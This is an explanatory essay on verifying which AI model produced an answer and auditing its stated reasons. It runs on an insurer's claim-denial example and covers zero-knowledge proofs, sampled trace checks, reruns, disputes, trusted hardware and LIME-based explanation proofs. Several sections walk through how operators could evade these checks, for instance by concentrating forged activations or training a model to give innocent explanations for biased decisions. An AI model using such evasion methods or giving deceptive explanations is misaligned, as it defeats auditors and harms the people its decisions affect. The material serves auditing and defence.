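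The proof therefore has to cover the choice of *u* as well. The insurer can compute each *u* by hashing the claim's seed, which the customer helped to set, together with the token's position in the reply. FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, avoids the issue by covering only greedy decoding, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026). In greedy decoding, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so it would pay this claim every time.

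An insurer can still search for a denial by changing the layout of the input. It might put the policy before the claim form instead of after it, or add a blank line. Ten such choices, each with two options, give 1,024 versions of the same file, and in a close case some of them may well produce a denial. The insurer should therefore commit to the layout of the file along with its instructions.

It also needs a rule that each claim gets one run. A proof of inference can't enforce that rule, because it shows that a run gives a certain result but doesn't reveal runs the insurer deleted. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) describes a similar gap in a proposed use of FlashProve. A regulator might require a company to prove that its chips were serving a model to users, but the proofs could not rule out that the company was also training another model elsewhere.

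### Proofs for larger and larger models

Tobin South and colleagues proposed an early commit-then-challenge scheme for AI models in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024). The provider runs a model with fixed, private weights on a benchmark and publishes a proof of its score. A user who later suspects that the provider has swapped models can challenge it to prove that the model now answering has the same weights. The published score is vulnerable to the attack by Luck and colleagues if the provider knew the benchmark in advance, but the challenge is still useful.

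Proving only the challenged answers saves a lot of computation. Suppose customers challenge one decision in 1,000 at random, and an insurer uses the wrong model for all 10,000 claims in a month. The chance that nobody challenges any of them is about 1 in 22,000. As with any challenge, the insurer must commit to each answer beforehand.

In the same year, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which handles softmax with lookup tables and runs the prover on a GPU, the type of chip that most AI models run on. It could prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That is fast enough for an occasional challenge but far too slow for a busy service.

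Later work focused mostly on making the pieces more efficient and easier to combine. ZKTorch (2025), by Bing-Jyue Chen, Lilia Tang and Daniel Kang, breaks a model into standard operations, proves each with a method suited to it, and merges the proofs. The merged proofs were at most a third the size of those from specialised methods. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion to keep the final proof the same size however large the model is. It applies this method, which needs no secret set-up, to a version of DeepSeek.

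*NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) proves a language model's computation one layer at a time. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey posted on GitHub, reports that verifying one layer takes 24 milliseconds and that, in one comparison, the proofs were about 70 times smaller than those of an older tool, EZKL. But a customer must verify every layer and the connections between layers before she knows anything about the decision.

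The first proof for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters took 14.3 hours to produce. An open-source system called VerInf generated it on one small desktop machine, for a 1,000-token run of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. According to 孙, the proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took longer to check than to produce, about 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores.

### FlashProve

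Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which its researchers built with colleagues at several institutions, including EPFL in Switzerland and MIT. They tested it on the same Meta model. In the main test, one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, processed about 110 tokens a second. Each proof covered a window of 1,024 tokens and was 18.78 megabytes, and a computer without a GPU could check it in about 17 seconds. The proof is about 5,000 times smaller than VerInf's, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the hardware and exact tasks differed.

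The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that this preparation covers about 16 million requests, which would last the insurer more than a century at 10,000 claims a month. Each customer downloads about 6 megabytes of data about the model once, then one proof per request. Like STARKs, the proofs rely on hash functions.

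Much of the speed comes from the design of Maverick, a "mixture of experts". The layers that use this design each have 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one for each token. One further block processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. According to 孙, FlashProve proves that the blocks that ran were computed correctly and that the router picked the right ones. Without the second proof, an operator could send a claim through whichever block gave the harshest answer. The verifier doesn't learn which blocks the router picked, but the model's architecture is public, which AI companies that keep their architectures secret may dislike.

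Proving requests in batches also reduces the time per request, because the requests share some of the work of checking the weights. A single proof takes about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or just over nine seconds per request.

The headline speed of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one token of output, the first after the prompt. For the insurer, such a proof might cover the word "Deny" but not the explanation after it. In another test, FlashProve checked every token of the reply, and the proving time did not measurably change. A model has to write its reply one token at a time, but a single pass over the finished text gives the scores at every position. In that test, FlashProve's speed was about 39 tokens a second, counting only the reply tokens it checked.

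Proving an output takes about 72 times as much GPU time as prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Writing a long reply takes more GPU time per token than reading does, so the multiple might be smaller for an agent that writes a lot.

One sceptic quoted by 孙 asked who would pay for this. An insurer probably could. If every claim fitted into one window, the figures above would work out as follows for batches of 24:

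| | One claim | A sample of 300 | All 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving, on one H100 | 9.3 seconds | 46 minutes | 26 hours |
| Size of the proofs | 18.78 MB | 5.6 GB | 188 GB |
| Checking, one after another | 17 seconds | 85 minutes | 47 hours |

A day or so of one GPU each month is a modest expense for a company that handles 10,000 claims. The bigger obstacle is the context window, which holds 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, for the instructions, the relevant policy terms, the claim and the reply. A 50-page claim file might need 30 times as much. An agent may also call the model repeatedly, perhaps once to summarise the plumber's report and again to decide. Each call needs its own proof, and FlashProve doesn't cover the software that passes text between calls.

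FlashProve returns the answer first and proves it later on separate hardware. The delay hardly matters for a denial letter, which the customer can contest next week, but it matters more for an agent that sends a payment, since the money may be gone before anyone finds that the proof is missing.

The team also proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), they did this because Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and people can find Claude's choices hard to audit.

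Even when a protocol has been proved sound, the program people run may not match it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The Lean version accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ version agreed with it on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always agree. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

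No such tools cover the prover. A bug in the prover shouldn't let a false claim past a sound verifier, but it could break the masking that hides the weights. That would hurt the insurer rather than its customers.

Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", and has announced no commercial deployment. Companies can currently show an auditor only much weaker proof. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the proof available in production is limited to logs, and Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use AI models, doesn't record these logs unless the customer turns them on.

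### What the kitchen claimant learns

Suppose the insurer decided the kitchen claim using an integer model with greedy decoding, the claim file fit in the context window, and the proof covers every token of the reply. The customer confirms that the commitment is the one the insurer published in January, downloads the proof, and runs the verifier, which accepts it. Verification takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so an ordinary laptop with enough memory might be able to run it.

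She now has very strong evidence that the committed model, given the text in front of her, wrote "Deny. The leak was gradual." The insurer can't have used a cheaper model for her claim, or had an employee write a better reason after she complained. Nor can it plausibly say in court that the model wrote something else.

The input may be more useful to her than the proof. To let her check anything, the insurer had to show her the exact text the model read. If that text contains a false record, such as a six-week leak instead of Tuesday's burst pipe, she can see the mistake, and the proof helps her by tying the denial to that record.

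If the input is accurate, she is not much closer to knowing whether her postcode mattered. The proof would be just as valid for a model trained to treat her district harshly. She would need at least a proof of a second run with the postcode changed.

The stated reason is part of the output, so the proof covers it as well as the word "Deny". It shows that the model wrote that the leak was gradual, but not that the model denied the claim for that reason. Any influence of the postcode would be in the execution trace, which the proof hides from her. Running Maverick takes roughly 17 billion multiplications for each token in her file, and the insurer could prove every one of them correct even if the postcode had decided the claim.

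## Cheaper checks and what they give up

Proving one of the insurer's decisions with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as having the model read the file. An insurer with 10,000 short claims a month could manage that, but a company whose model answers millions of requests a day probably couldn't. Methods that need less GPU time check only part of the computation, or rely on a second computer or a chipmaker. Each replaces some of the mathematics with an assumption about how the operator would cheat or whom the verifier can trust.

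### One random path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues have the operator commit to the whole execution trace and then open a tiny part of it. Their protocol works as follows:

1. A trustworthy party publishes a commitment to the model's weights once training ends.
2. The operator runs the model on a request. It sends the answer, together with the root of a Merkle tree over all the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons produced along the way.
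3. The verifier sends a random challenge.
4. The challenge picks one number in the output layer, then one of the numbers that feed into it, then one that feeds into that, and so on back to the input.
5. For each number on this path, the operator opens the number itself, all the numbers that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The verifier redoes each of these calculations and rejects the answer if any of them is wrong.

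A toy network shows why the path matters. Suppose a claim consists of two numbers, 1 and 2. One middle neuron adds them to get 3, and another adds twice the first number to the second to get 4. The output is twice the first neuron's value minus the second's, which is 2. A positive output means "pay", but the insurer wants to deny the claim, so it reports −3.

If the insurer changes nothing else, only one of the three calculations is wrong, so a verifier that checked one random neuron would catch the lie a third of the time. In the researchers' test on Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model with 7 billion weights, the trace held about 50 million numbers, so a random check would almost certainly miss a single false one. Single-neuron checks are also poor at detecting a substituted model. Anchuri and colleagues found that related models behave almost identically in their early layers and diverge mainly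 in the late ones, so a check of an early neuron will usually miss the substitution. A path always starts at the output and goes through every layer. In the toy network, it exposes the −3 at the first step.

With this method, committing to the Llama-2-7B trace took 5.8 milliseconds, and the verifier checked the proof, which was about 3.4 megabytes, in about 12 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM, which proves every step, took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it, although its proof was only 183 kilobytes. The faster method's proof is larger mainly because it contains raw activations and weights, so each check reveals a little of the model. An insurer that answered enough checks would reveal a good deal of it. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the path check in a zero-knowledge proof, which should still take far less compute than proving the whole computation,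 but they haven't built this.

### Swapped models and forged traces

The researchers' main evidence concerns an operator that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. They compared the basic version of Llama-2-7B with the version Meta trained further for conversation. Their weights differ by only about 5 per cent on average. When the researchers put one model's activations through the other's weights, the results were off by an average of 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last, and checking random paths revealed the difference. An insurer that saved money by running a smaller model on everybody's claims would very probably fail this check.

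They also tried to forge traces. In one attack, they swapped the scores of the model's most and least likely next words, then adjusted the numbers near the start of the network to fit the new answer. Across several million paths, the closest forgery was off by 0.031. But the attacks they report spread the changes widely, and a cheater can do better by concentrating them.

In the toy network, the insurer can change the second middle number from 4 to 9 as well. The output calculation is now correct, because 2 × 3 − 9 = −3. The path then continues to one of the two middle neurons at random, and only the second would reveal the change, so the insurer escapes detection half the time. If a cheat changes one neuron in a layer of *N*, a single path catches it with probability 1/*N*. Llama-2-7B's layers are 4,096 neurons wide, so the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance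 of finding one altered number. At 3.4 megabytes per path, the proofs would total about 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model, although overlaps between paths would reduce this.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge the 1/*N* limit and leave protection against arbitrary cheating by language model operators as an open problem. They argue that their results do cover arbitrary cheating when a model has only two possible answers, because cheating can then only flip the answer. The toy network counts against this, since it has two possible answers and the insurer flipped one by altering a single middle number.

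The method therefore suits a customer who suspects that a provider is serving every customer a cheaper model. Such a provider has to cheat on many requests, and even a modest chance of detection on each can deter it if the penalty is large enough. The method offers much less to the woman with the wet kitchen, whose insurer might have tampered with only one decision. It also has no secure version yet that works without a live verifier, because an operator that computed its own challenge could keep changing the commitment until it got a convenient path.

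### Checking the layers that matter most

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) also samples the trace, but does most of its checking in the layers that most affect the answer. Randomly disturbing different layers of several models showed that some affect the answer far more than others, and the system estimates from the weights which layers those are. The operator commits to the activations as polynomials in several variables, which preserve the grid layout of the data and are faster to compute than one long polynomial. Once the commitment is public, the verifier picks layers and entries, then recomputes each chosen entry from the committed inputs and the model's weights, allowing for a small rounding error.

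On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, this added 98.6 milliseconds to a run of about ten seconds, or 0.97 per cent, and checking took 12 milliseconds. In tests, the system detected 96.02 per cent of attacks. It did about as well on newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The verifier needs no GPU, but it needs the weights, so an insurer that regards its model as a trade secret would have to trust the auditor with it.

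Aiming the checks makes them more predictable. In tests where the verifier always checked the highest-ranked layers, an attacker that knew this could tamper with the others and never be caught. Only about 4 per cent of those attacks changed the answer, but an attacker could try attacks in private until it found one that did. When the verifier chose layers entirely at random, about 20 per cent of attacks escaped, including 10.6 per cent that changed the answer. Baser and colleagues recommend mixing the two methods so that every layer has some chance of being checked.

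The paper states that its system doesn't prove that the whole computation was correct. It can miss errors smaller than the rounding allowance and errors in layers the verifier didn't choose. Like some of the smallest full proofs, it also needs a secret set-up, and anyone who kept the secret numbers could open a commitment to false values.

### Running the model again

The most obvious check is to repeat the computation. The regulator draws 300 committed claims, and a laboratory loads the committed weights and compares its results with the insurer's. This takes less computing than the original run because the laboratory already has the reply and can process it in a single pass.

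The results often don't match exactly, even when everybody is honest. Computers store floating-point numbers to a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the split can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling, so the same claim may get slightly different scores from one run to the next.

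These differences are usually harmless, but even a tiny one can change the decision when "pay" and "deny" are nearly tied. It can also change one word in an explanation, and because the model chooses each word based on the earlier ones, the rest of the text may then change too.

An operator can remove the variation by fixing the order of every addition, or by using whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Any mismatch is then evidence of an error or a lie. But both methods restrict how the operator can run its chips. Guo, Qu and colleagues consider whole-number arithmetic too inefficient on modern GPUs for a commercial service (*IMMACULATE*, 2026). The laboratory would also have to reproduce the operator's settings exactly, which is difficult on different hardware.

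The alternative is to accept small differences. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, measured how small they are. They gave models sequences of three tokens and recorded the score of every possible next token at each position. Then they compared runs by adding up all the differences in the scores:

| What changed between the two runs | Smallest or largest total difference |
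|---|---|
| Only the number of requests processed together | At most 10.9 |
| One further step of training on one example | At least 471 |
| Slight compression of the weight tables | At least 833 |
| Weights stored with 8-bit precision | At least 3,499 |

Pal and colleagues recommend a cut-off between 15 and 20, well above the honest differences and far below the smallest dishonest one. This is encouraging for a regulator because even a very small change to the model was easy to detect. But the models had at most 8 billion weights and the texts were three tokens long, so the gap between honest and dishonest differences might be narrower for a large model that reads a whole claim file.

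In their own protocol, the customer encrypts a request and hides three extra tokens in it. The provider runs the model on the encrypted text and can't tell which tokens are the test. The customer then compares the scores for those three tokens with a table that a trusted party computed in advance. One version is about 15 times faster than the leading zero-knowledge method. The protocol wouldn't work for checking the insurer, which has to read its customers' claims, but the insurer could use it to check a company that runs a publicly available model on its behalf.

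TOPLOC stores a fingerprint of the strongest activations in the model's last layer, at about 8 bytes per token. A checker reruns the model and compares fingerprints, allowing for rounding. In tests by Baser and colleagues, the checker needed about 71 gigabytes of GPU memory and detected 82.59 per cent of attacks, compared with 96.02 per cent for their own system. They designed some of the attacks to leave the last layer almost unchanged, so the comparison favours their system.

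Any allowance for rounding gives a dishonest operator some freedom. If a claim is so close that either decision falls within the allowance, the insurer can choose either one and still pass the check. It could deny all the near-ties in one district and pay all those in another. One way to prevent this would be for the insurer to declare in advance how it will handle near-ties, for instance by paying them or sending them to an employee.

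Rerunning also requires someone other than the operator to have the weights. To avoid this, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the operator commit to records of its computers' work, and that the verifier then challenge it to enter a random subset into a secure machine. The verifier relies on the machine to report accurately in an agreed format, and the operator relies on it to reveal nothing else. The proposal would use repeated computation and physical monitoring for now, and switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

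### Auditors who pose as customers

Guo and colleagues combine a tolerance for rounding with occasional proofs. The provider publishes a commitment to a high-precision version of its model. With each reply, it also sends the customer a commitment to the scores used to select the reply's tokens. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, and only after receiving a reply does it identify itself and demand a proof. The provider then reruns the request at high precision, forcing the same tokens as before so that the two texts can't diverge, and proves how far the new scores are from the committed ones.

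For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, an honest run produced a large discrepancy in about 0.017 per cent of choices. The figure rose to 1.7 per cent with lower-precision 8-bit arithmetic and 11 per cent with a substitute model of 8 billion weights. To judge a single request, the researchers set a threshold that they estimate would wrongly flag fewer than one honest request in 100,000. At that threshold, the audit caught between 42 and 99 per cent of requests that went to a substitute model, depending on the model and the type of question, but only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of requests run with lower-precision arithmetic.

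Low detection rates are tolerable if the auditor makes enough requests. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and the audit detects only 1 per cent of the cheating, about 3,000 audited requests give a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider at least once. Keeping the records slowed the service by no more than 1 per cent. Proving an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as running it, but a large provider would have to prove fewer than one request in 100,000.

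The insurer is too small for this method, since it receives 10,000 claims a month and the researchers' main example has 3,000 audited requests a day. A regulator would also have to invent policyholders, addresses and plumbers' reports that the insurer couldn't tell from real ones. Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats on at least a tenth of its requests, either to save computing costs or to overcharge. An insurer that treats one district harshly may use as much computing as an honest one. The method is better suited to an insurer that wants to check on the company supplying its model.

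The prototype produces its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor, although the researchers present the method as avoiding trusted hardware. It doesn't need special GPUs, but a dishonest provider that could forge the processor's signature could forge the audit. A full cryptographic proof would remove this weakness but require much more computation.

### When two computers disagree

A referee can also use a dispute between two servers to determine what a neural network computed, as long as one of the servers is honest. In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, each server commits to a list of the network's activations in a fixed order, where each entry includes a hash of everything before it. The referee uses the halving method to find the first number on which the servers differ, which takes 26 rounds for a trace of 50 million numbers. The servers then open the numbers and weights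 used to compute that number, and the referee calculates it.

The last step requires an exact match, so a rounding difference can let a false result stand. Suppose the insurer changes a number in layer 30 to turn "pay" into "deny", and an honest laboratory disputes the result. The laboratory's chip rounds one number in layer 2 differently from the insurer's. The search looks for the first disagreement, so it stops at layer 2, where neither side has lied. If the referee's computer rounds that number as the insurer's did, the insurer wins without anyone checking layer 30.

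*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by requiring settings under which every honest run matches to the last bit. Its search first finds the layer where the two runs diverge, then the matrix multiplication within that layer. The referee could instead ignore differences below a limit, but the limit would have to prevent a cheat from building up a large error from many small ones.

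Disputes also take time. According to Chan and colleagues, systems that accept a result unless somebody challenges it typically allow seven days for challenges, so a customer could wait a week for a denial to become final. If the agent has already paid a fraudster, a successful challenge six days later comes too late. Somebody also has to rerun the insurer's decisions to find ones to challenge, which again means giving the weights to an outsider.

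### Trusting the chip

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a computer designed so that the owner can't read or alter its contents. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it and can then issue an attestation, a statement signed with a secret key that the chipmaker vouches for. In the design by Chan and colleagues, the signature covers a hash of the request, a hash of the reply and a nonce, and ties them to the hash of the program. The customer checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the published one.

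The hash identifies the program, but in this design the program loads the weights after it starts. The program must therefore check the weights against the insurer's commitment before using them, and somebody has to read its code to confirm that it does.

This method is fast. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20 per cent on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Chan and colleagues cite about 15 per cent. Checking a signature takes almost no work. The weights also stay hidden from the customer and even from a cloud company that owns the machine. Guo and colleagues point out that only certain Nvidia chips offer this protection for GPUs, so companies that use other AI chips would need expensive changes.

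In exchange, the customer has to trust the hardware, which can be compromised. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a cheap attack that defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker needs control of the operating system and, as SecurityWeek reports, physical access to the server, but can then extract the keys that sign attestations and run AI models with no protection. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

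The need for physical access shouldn't reassure the insurer's customers, because an insurer that keeps its own servers already has that access and controls the operating system. It is more of an obstacle to outside hackers, who would have to break into a data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers behind another 2025 attack advised networks that rely on such hardware not to let just anyone contribute a machine. A regulator could follow the same advice by accepting attestations only from machines held by a company with no stake in the claims.

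Problems in 2026 came from software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two November incidents at companies that sell access to AI models on protected hardware. One company's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, attackers exploited a flaw in the software that served the model inside the protected area. An attestation can correctly identify a program that has a security hole. Volunteers had pointed out part of the second weakness in August but missed the steps that made it dangerous. According to Miller, professional auditors have examined this kind of software only once, in 2025.

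Chan and colleagues propose combining several methods. The customer accepts an attested answer at once, outsiders can dispute it afterwards, and the operator must supply a full proof for about one request in 100, chosen at random. An operator that had broken its own chip would still risk exposure. The researchers, who work for a company in this business, tested the idea only in simulations. Even at one request in 100, the random proofs would add about 72 per cent to the work of reading the text, at FlashProve's rate.

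### What companies use now

Trusted hardware is the furthest along. Several smaller companies already sell AI services that run on it, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing one. Blockchain networks use disputes to check ordinary programs, but using them to check large neural networks is still mostly a research proposal. The random-path check, TensorCommitments, IMMACULATE and FlashProve are research prototypes.

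Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including monitoring, enforcement and verification. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. But Ansari concludes that this readiness holds only if the company deploying the model cooperates, and that no method was adequate against a state determined to evade it. An insurer under audit has far fewer resources than a state, but it is the company deploying the model and may have reasons not to cooperate.

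The table compares the methods. Its figures come from different models and machines, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Cost to the operator | Cost to the verifier | Are the weights secret? | What the verifier must trust | What can pass undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof, FlashProve | About 72 times the GPU time of reading the text | About 17 seconds, 18.78 MB | Yes | The cryptography and the verifier's software | False inputs; extra runs that the operator deleted |
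| Random path, Anchuri and colleagues | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | About 12 milliseconds, 3.4 MB | No, each check reveals some | That a cheat would swap the whole model | A lie concentrated in a few neurons |
| Chosen layers, Baser and colleagues | 0.97 per cent of running time | About 12 milliseconds | No, the verifier needs them | The secret set-up | Small errors; errors in unchecked layers |
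| Undercover audit, Guo and colleagues | Up to 1 per cent of speed, plus 400 to 900 times the running time for each audited request | Thousands of test requests | Yes | That the operator can't recognise auditors; Intel's hardware, in the prototype | Rare or targeted cheating |
| Rerunning a sample | Keeping committed records | A computer that can run the model | No, unless both sides trust a secure machine | Whoever does the rerun | Near-ties; cheating outside the sample |
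| Dispute between two servers | Hashing the trace; a second full run by the other server | 26 rounds and one small calculation | No, the other server needs them | That one server is honest and both round alike | A lie that both servers tell |
| Trusted hardware | About 15 to 20 per cent | Checking a signature | Yes | The chipmaker, the software and whoever holds the machine | Forged attestations; flaws in the approved program |

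## Checking a stated reason against other cases

A proof of inference can't show the customer with the wet kitchen that the gradual leak was the real reason for the denial. Nothing else in her claim can show this either, so the evidence has to come from other claims, real or invented.

### Why one explanation proves so little

The argument that nobody can catch Le Merrer and Trédan's dishonest bouncer from a single refusal has four premises:

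1. An explanation is a general claim. If white shoes explain one refusal, the bouncer must refuse everybody in white shoes.
2. The person he refuses can check only her own case, such as whether her shoes are white.
3. The bouncer can make up a new rule for each person.
4. For every person and every decision, some innocent rule gives that decision.

Honest and dishonest bouncers therefore both pass every check she can make, so she can't use the checks to tell which kind she has met.

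The innocent rules in the last premise are common. Every possible rule that uses only permitted features can be paired with its opposite, which admits everyone the first rule refuses and refuses everyone it admits. For any person, exactly one rule in each pair gives the decision the bouncer made. Half of all innocent rules would therefore serve as an excuse, and a bouncer who picked rules at random would need two tries on average to find one. No remedy can change this proportion, so a remedy has to let people see more than one case or stop the bouncer from changing his rule.

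### Comparing several cases

In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's examples, a club refuses a 62-year-old and blames his disguise, but would admit a 49-year-old in the same disguise. They call two people an incoherent pair if they are alike in every permitted feature but get different decisions. One such pair proves that the club uses a forbidden feature, provided its decisions aren't partly random. Every rule that uses a forbidden feature produces at least one incoherent pair, so trying every possible input would always reveal one.

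Finding one with a realistic number of questions is harder. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to judge credit risk from a German bank's records of 1,000 customers. They took 50 real customers and gave each of them the sensitive features of the others. Swapping employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status together changed 4.25 per cent of the decisions. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent. They calculate that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent sure of finding a change, but those figures correspond to 99.9 per cent. For 99 per cent, the usual detection formula gives 107 and 1,704. Nobody can file 107 claims for the same kitchen floor, and a company can block a user who sends too many queries.

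Customers could pool their letters instead. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies an auditor or group of users who collect many decisions with their explanations and look for contradictions. The number of decisions they need can be extremely large, particularly when each decision depends on many features. It also depends heavily on how "local" the explanations are, meaning how small a neighbourhood of similar cases each one covers. If the insurer's explanation applies only to claims almost identical to hers, only an almost identical claim can contradict it. With 30 yes-or-no features there are over a billion possible claims, so 10,000 customers a month may never supply a match.

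Honest explanations can also make an audit quicker. *XAudit* (2022) finds that the saving varies enormously with the type of explanation and model. Its worst-case results are pessimistic, but in its experiments every type of explanation considerably reduced the average number of queries. It leaves incorrect explanations, the kind that worry the insurer's customers, to future work.

A prior commitment also stops the insurer from inventing a new rule for each person. Suppose the insurer has to commit to one rule before the month's claims arrive. By the pairing argument, half of all innocent rules match one decision, a quarter match two decisions on claims that differ in some permitted feature, and about one in a thousand match ten. None matches an incoherent pair. If the insurer wrote its rule at the end of the month instead, it could list every claim with its outcome, and that rule would fit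 all its decisions. An insurer can still commit to a mild rule and run a harsh model, so the regulator has to compare the rule's decisions with the model's on the same claims.

### ExpProof

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) stops the company from choosing its explanation by fixing the method that produces it. The method is LIME, a popular way to explain a complicated model's decision by fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs on similar inputs. For the kitchen claim, LIME might create 300 slightly altered claims and run the model on each. It would then find the weighted sum of features that best matches the model's decisions, with claims closer to the original counting more. The features with the largest weights are the explanation. Leak duration might get a weight of 0.62, the amount claimed 0.20 and the postcode 0.01.

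The protocol has a commitment phase and a phase that the company repeats for each customer:

1. The company commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. It also publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
2. The customer sends her data and a random number of her own.
3. The sum of the two numbers determines the altered inputs, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
4. The company runs the model on those inputs, fits the formula, and returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof.
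5. The customer checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

The proof covers the choice of altered inputs, the model's decision on each one and the fitting of the formula. Proving every step of the search for the best formula would take a lot of computation, so the company instead supplies the finished formula and a second calculation that gives a lower limit on the error of any such formula. If the supplied formula's error is very close to that limit, no other such formula can be much better.

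Producing a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. These figures are for tiny neural networks, with two layers of 16 neurons and 14 to 23 input features. A large language model would be far more demanding. At FlashProve's speed, proving the 300 runs behind one customer's explanation would take about 46 minutes of GPU time.

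ExpProof shows that the company computed the explanation as specified, but the explanation can still be misleading. Suppose the agent denies claims only from old houses in one district and new houses in another. Changing the postcode from one district to the other would then reverse every decision. But in a balanced sample, the agent denies half the claims from each district, half of those from old houses and half of those from new ones. LIME fits a formula that adds up a separate weight for each feature, so it would give both features a weight of zero and report that the postcode had no influence.

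LIME also fails if the agent denies all 300 altered claims, because the formula then has no difference in decisions to explain. Yadav and colleagues offer a version that first searches for the nearest claim the model would decide the other way, then explains the decisions around that claim. This version's proofs take nearly five minutes.

A dishonest company could also train its model to make biased decisions but produce innocent explanations for them. LIME's altered inputs are artificial, so a model might learn to recognise them and treat them fairly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent this, and that preventing it would require a proof of how the company trained the model.

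### Testing the promise about postcodes

An agent can state its own reasons without LIME, but someone still has to test them. A reason implies how the agent should decide other cases. If the agent denied the kitchen claim because the leak was gradual, it should pay when the plumber's report describes a sudden burst and nothing else changes. It should still deny the claim when only the postcode changes.

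Neither test is perfect. If the policy had also lapsed, the agent would rightly deny the claim even after a sudden burst, and its stated reason could still have been one of two good ones. The postcode test is simpler because the insurer has promised that the postcode never matters. With a commitment, it might work like this:

1. Before the month begins, the insurer commits to its rule, the model, the instructions and the layout of the file. It also agrees with the regulator how they will test the promise and what result will count as a breach.
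2. The insurer decides the month's claims and publishes a commitment to the records.
3. The regulator draws 300 claims at random. For each, it draws a replacement postcode from another district.
4. The insurer runs the committed model on the altered claims and proves the results, or a laboratory runs them.
5. The regulator compares the decisions. The insurer's promise predicts that all 300 will stay the same.

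The regulator should change the whole address, because if only the postcode changes, the file will contain a street in one town and a postcode in another, and the agent might reasonably suspect fraud. The regulator must also decide what to do about a flood-risk score that the insurer computes from the postcode. Leaving the score unchanged tests whether the agent uses the postcode directly, while recalculating it tests the full effect of living in a different district. The insurer should specify which of these its commitment covers, since an agent could pass the first test and fail the second.

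### What counts as a breach

Suppose the new postcodes change 12 of the 300 decisions. The insurer promised that the agent *never* uses the postcode, and the model always gives the same answer for the same file, so on a strict reading even one change is a breach. But irrelevant edits can also change a language model's answers. The regulator therefore repeats the test, changing only the claim's reference number, which should not matter to any insurer. Three decisions change, so some of the 12 may be close decisions that any small edit would have changed.

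The two sides could settle this by agreeing on a limit in advance. Suppose earlier tests have shown that harmless edits change about 1 per cent of decisions, or three in 300. If eight or more changes count as a breach, an honest insurer fails the test in about 1.1 per cent of months. The test catches an agent with a 4 per cent rate of change in about 91 per cent of months, but one with a 2 per cent rate in only 25 per cent. With a lower limit, the test would catch agents with a 2 per cent rate more often, but more honest insurers would fail. The insurer in this example fails because it has 12 changes.

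A limit on the total could hide real discrimination among the near-ties, so the regulator should also look at the individual claims that changed. It could rerun the kitchen claim with ten new addresses in the customer's district and ten across town. Suppose the agent denies the first ten and pays the other ten. If the district made no difference, the chance that all ten denials would fall in her district is 1 in 184,756, so this result would be strong evidence that the district mattered in her case.

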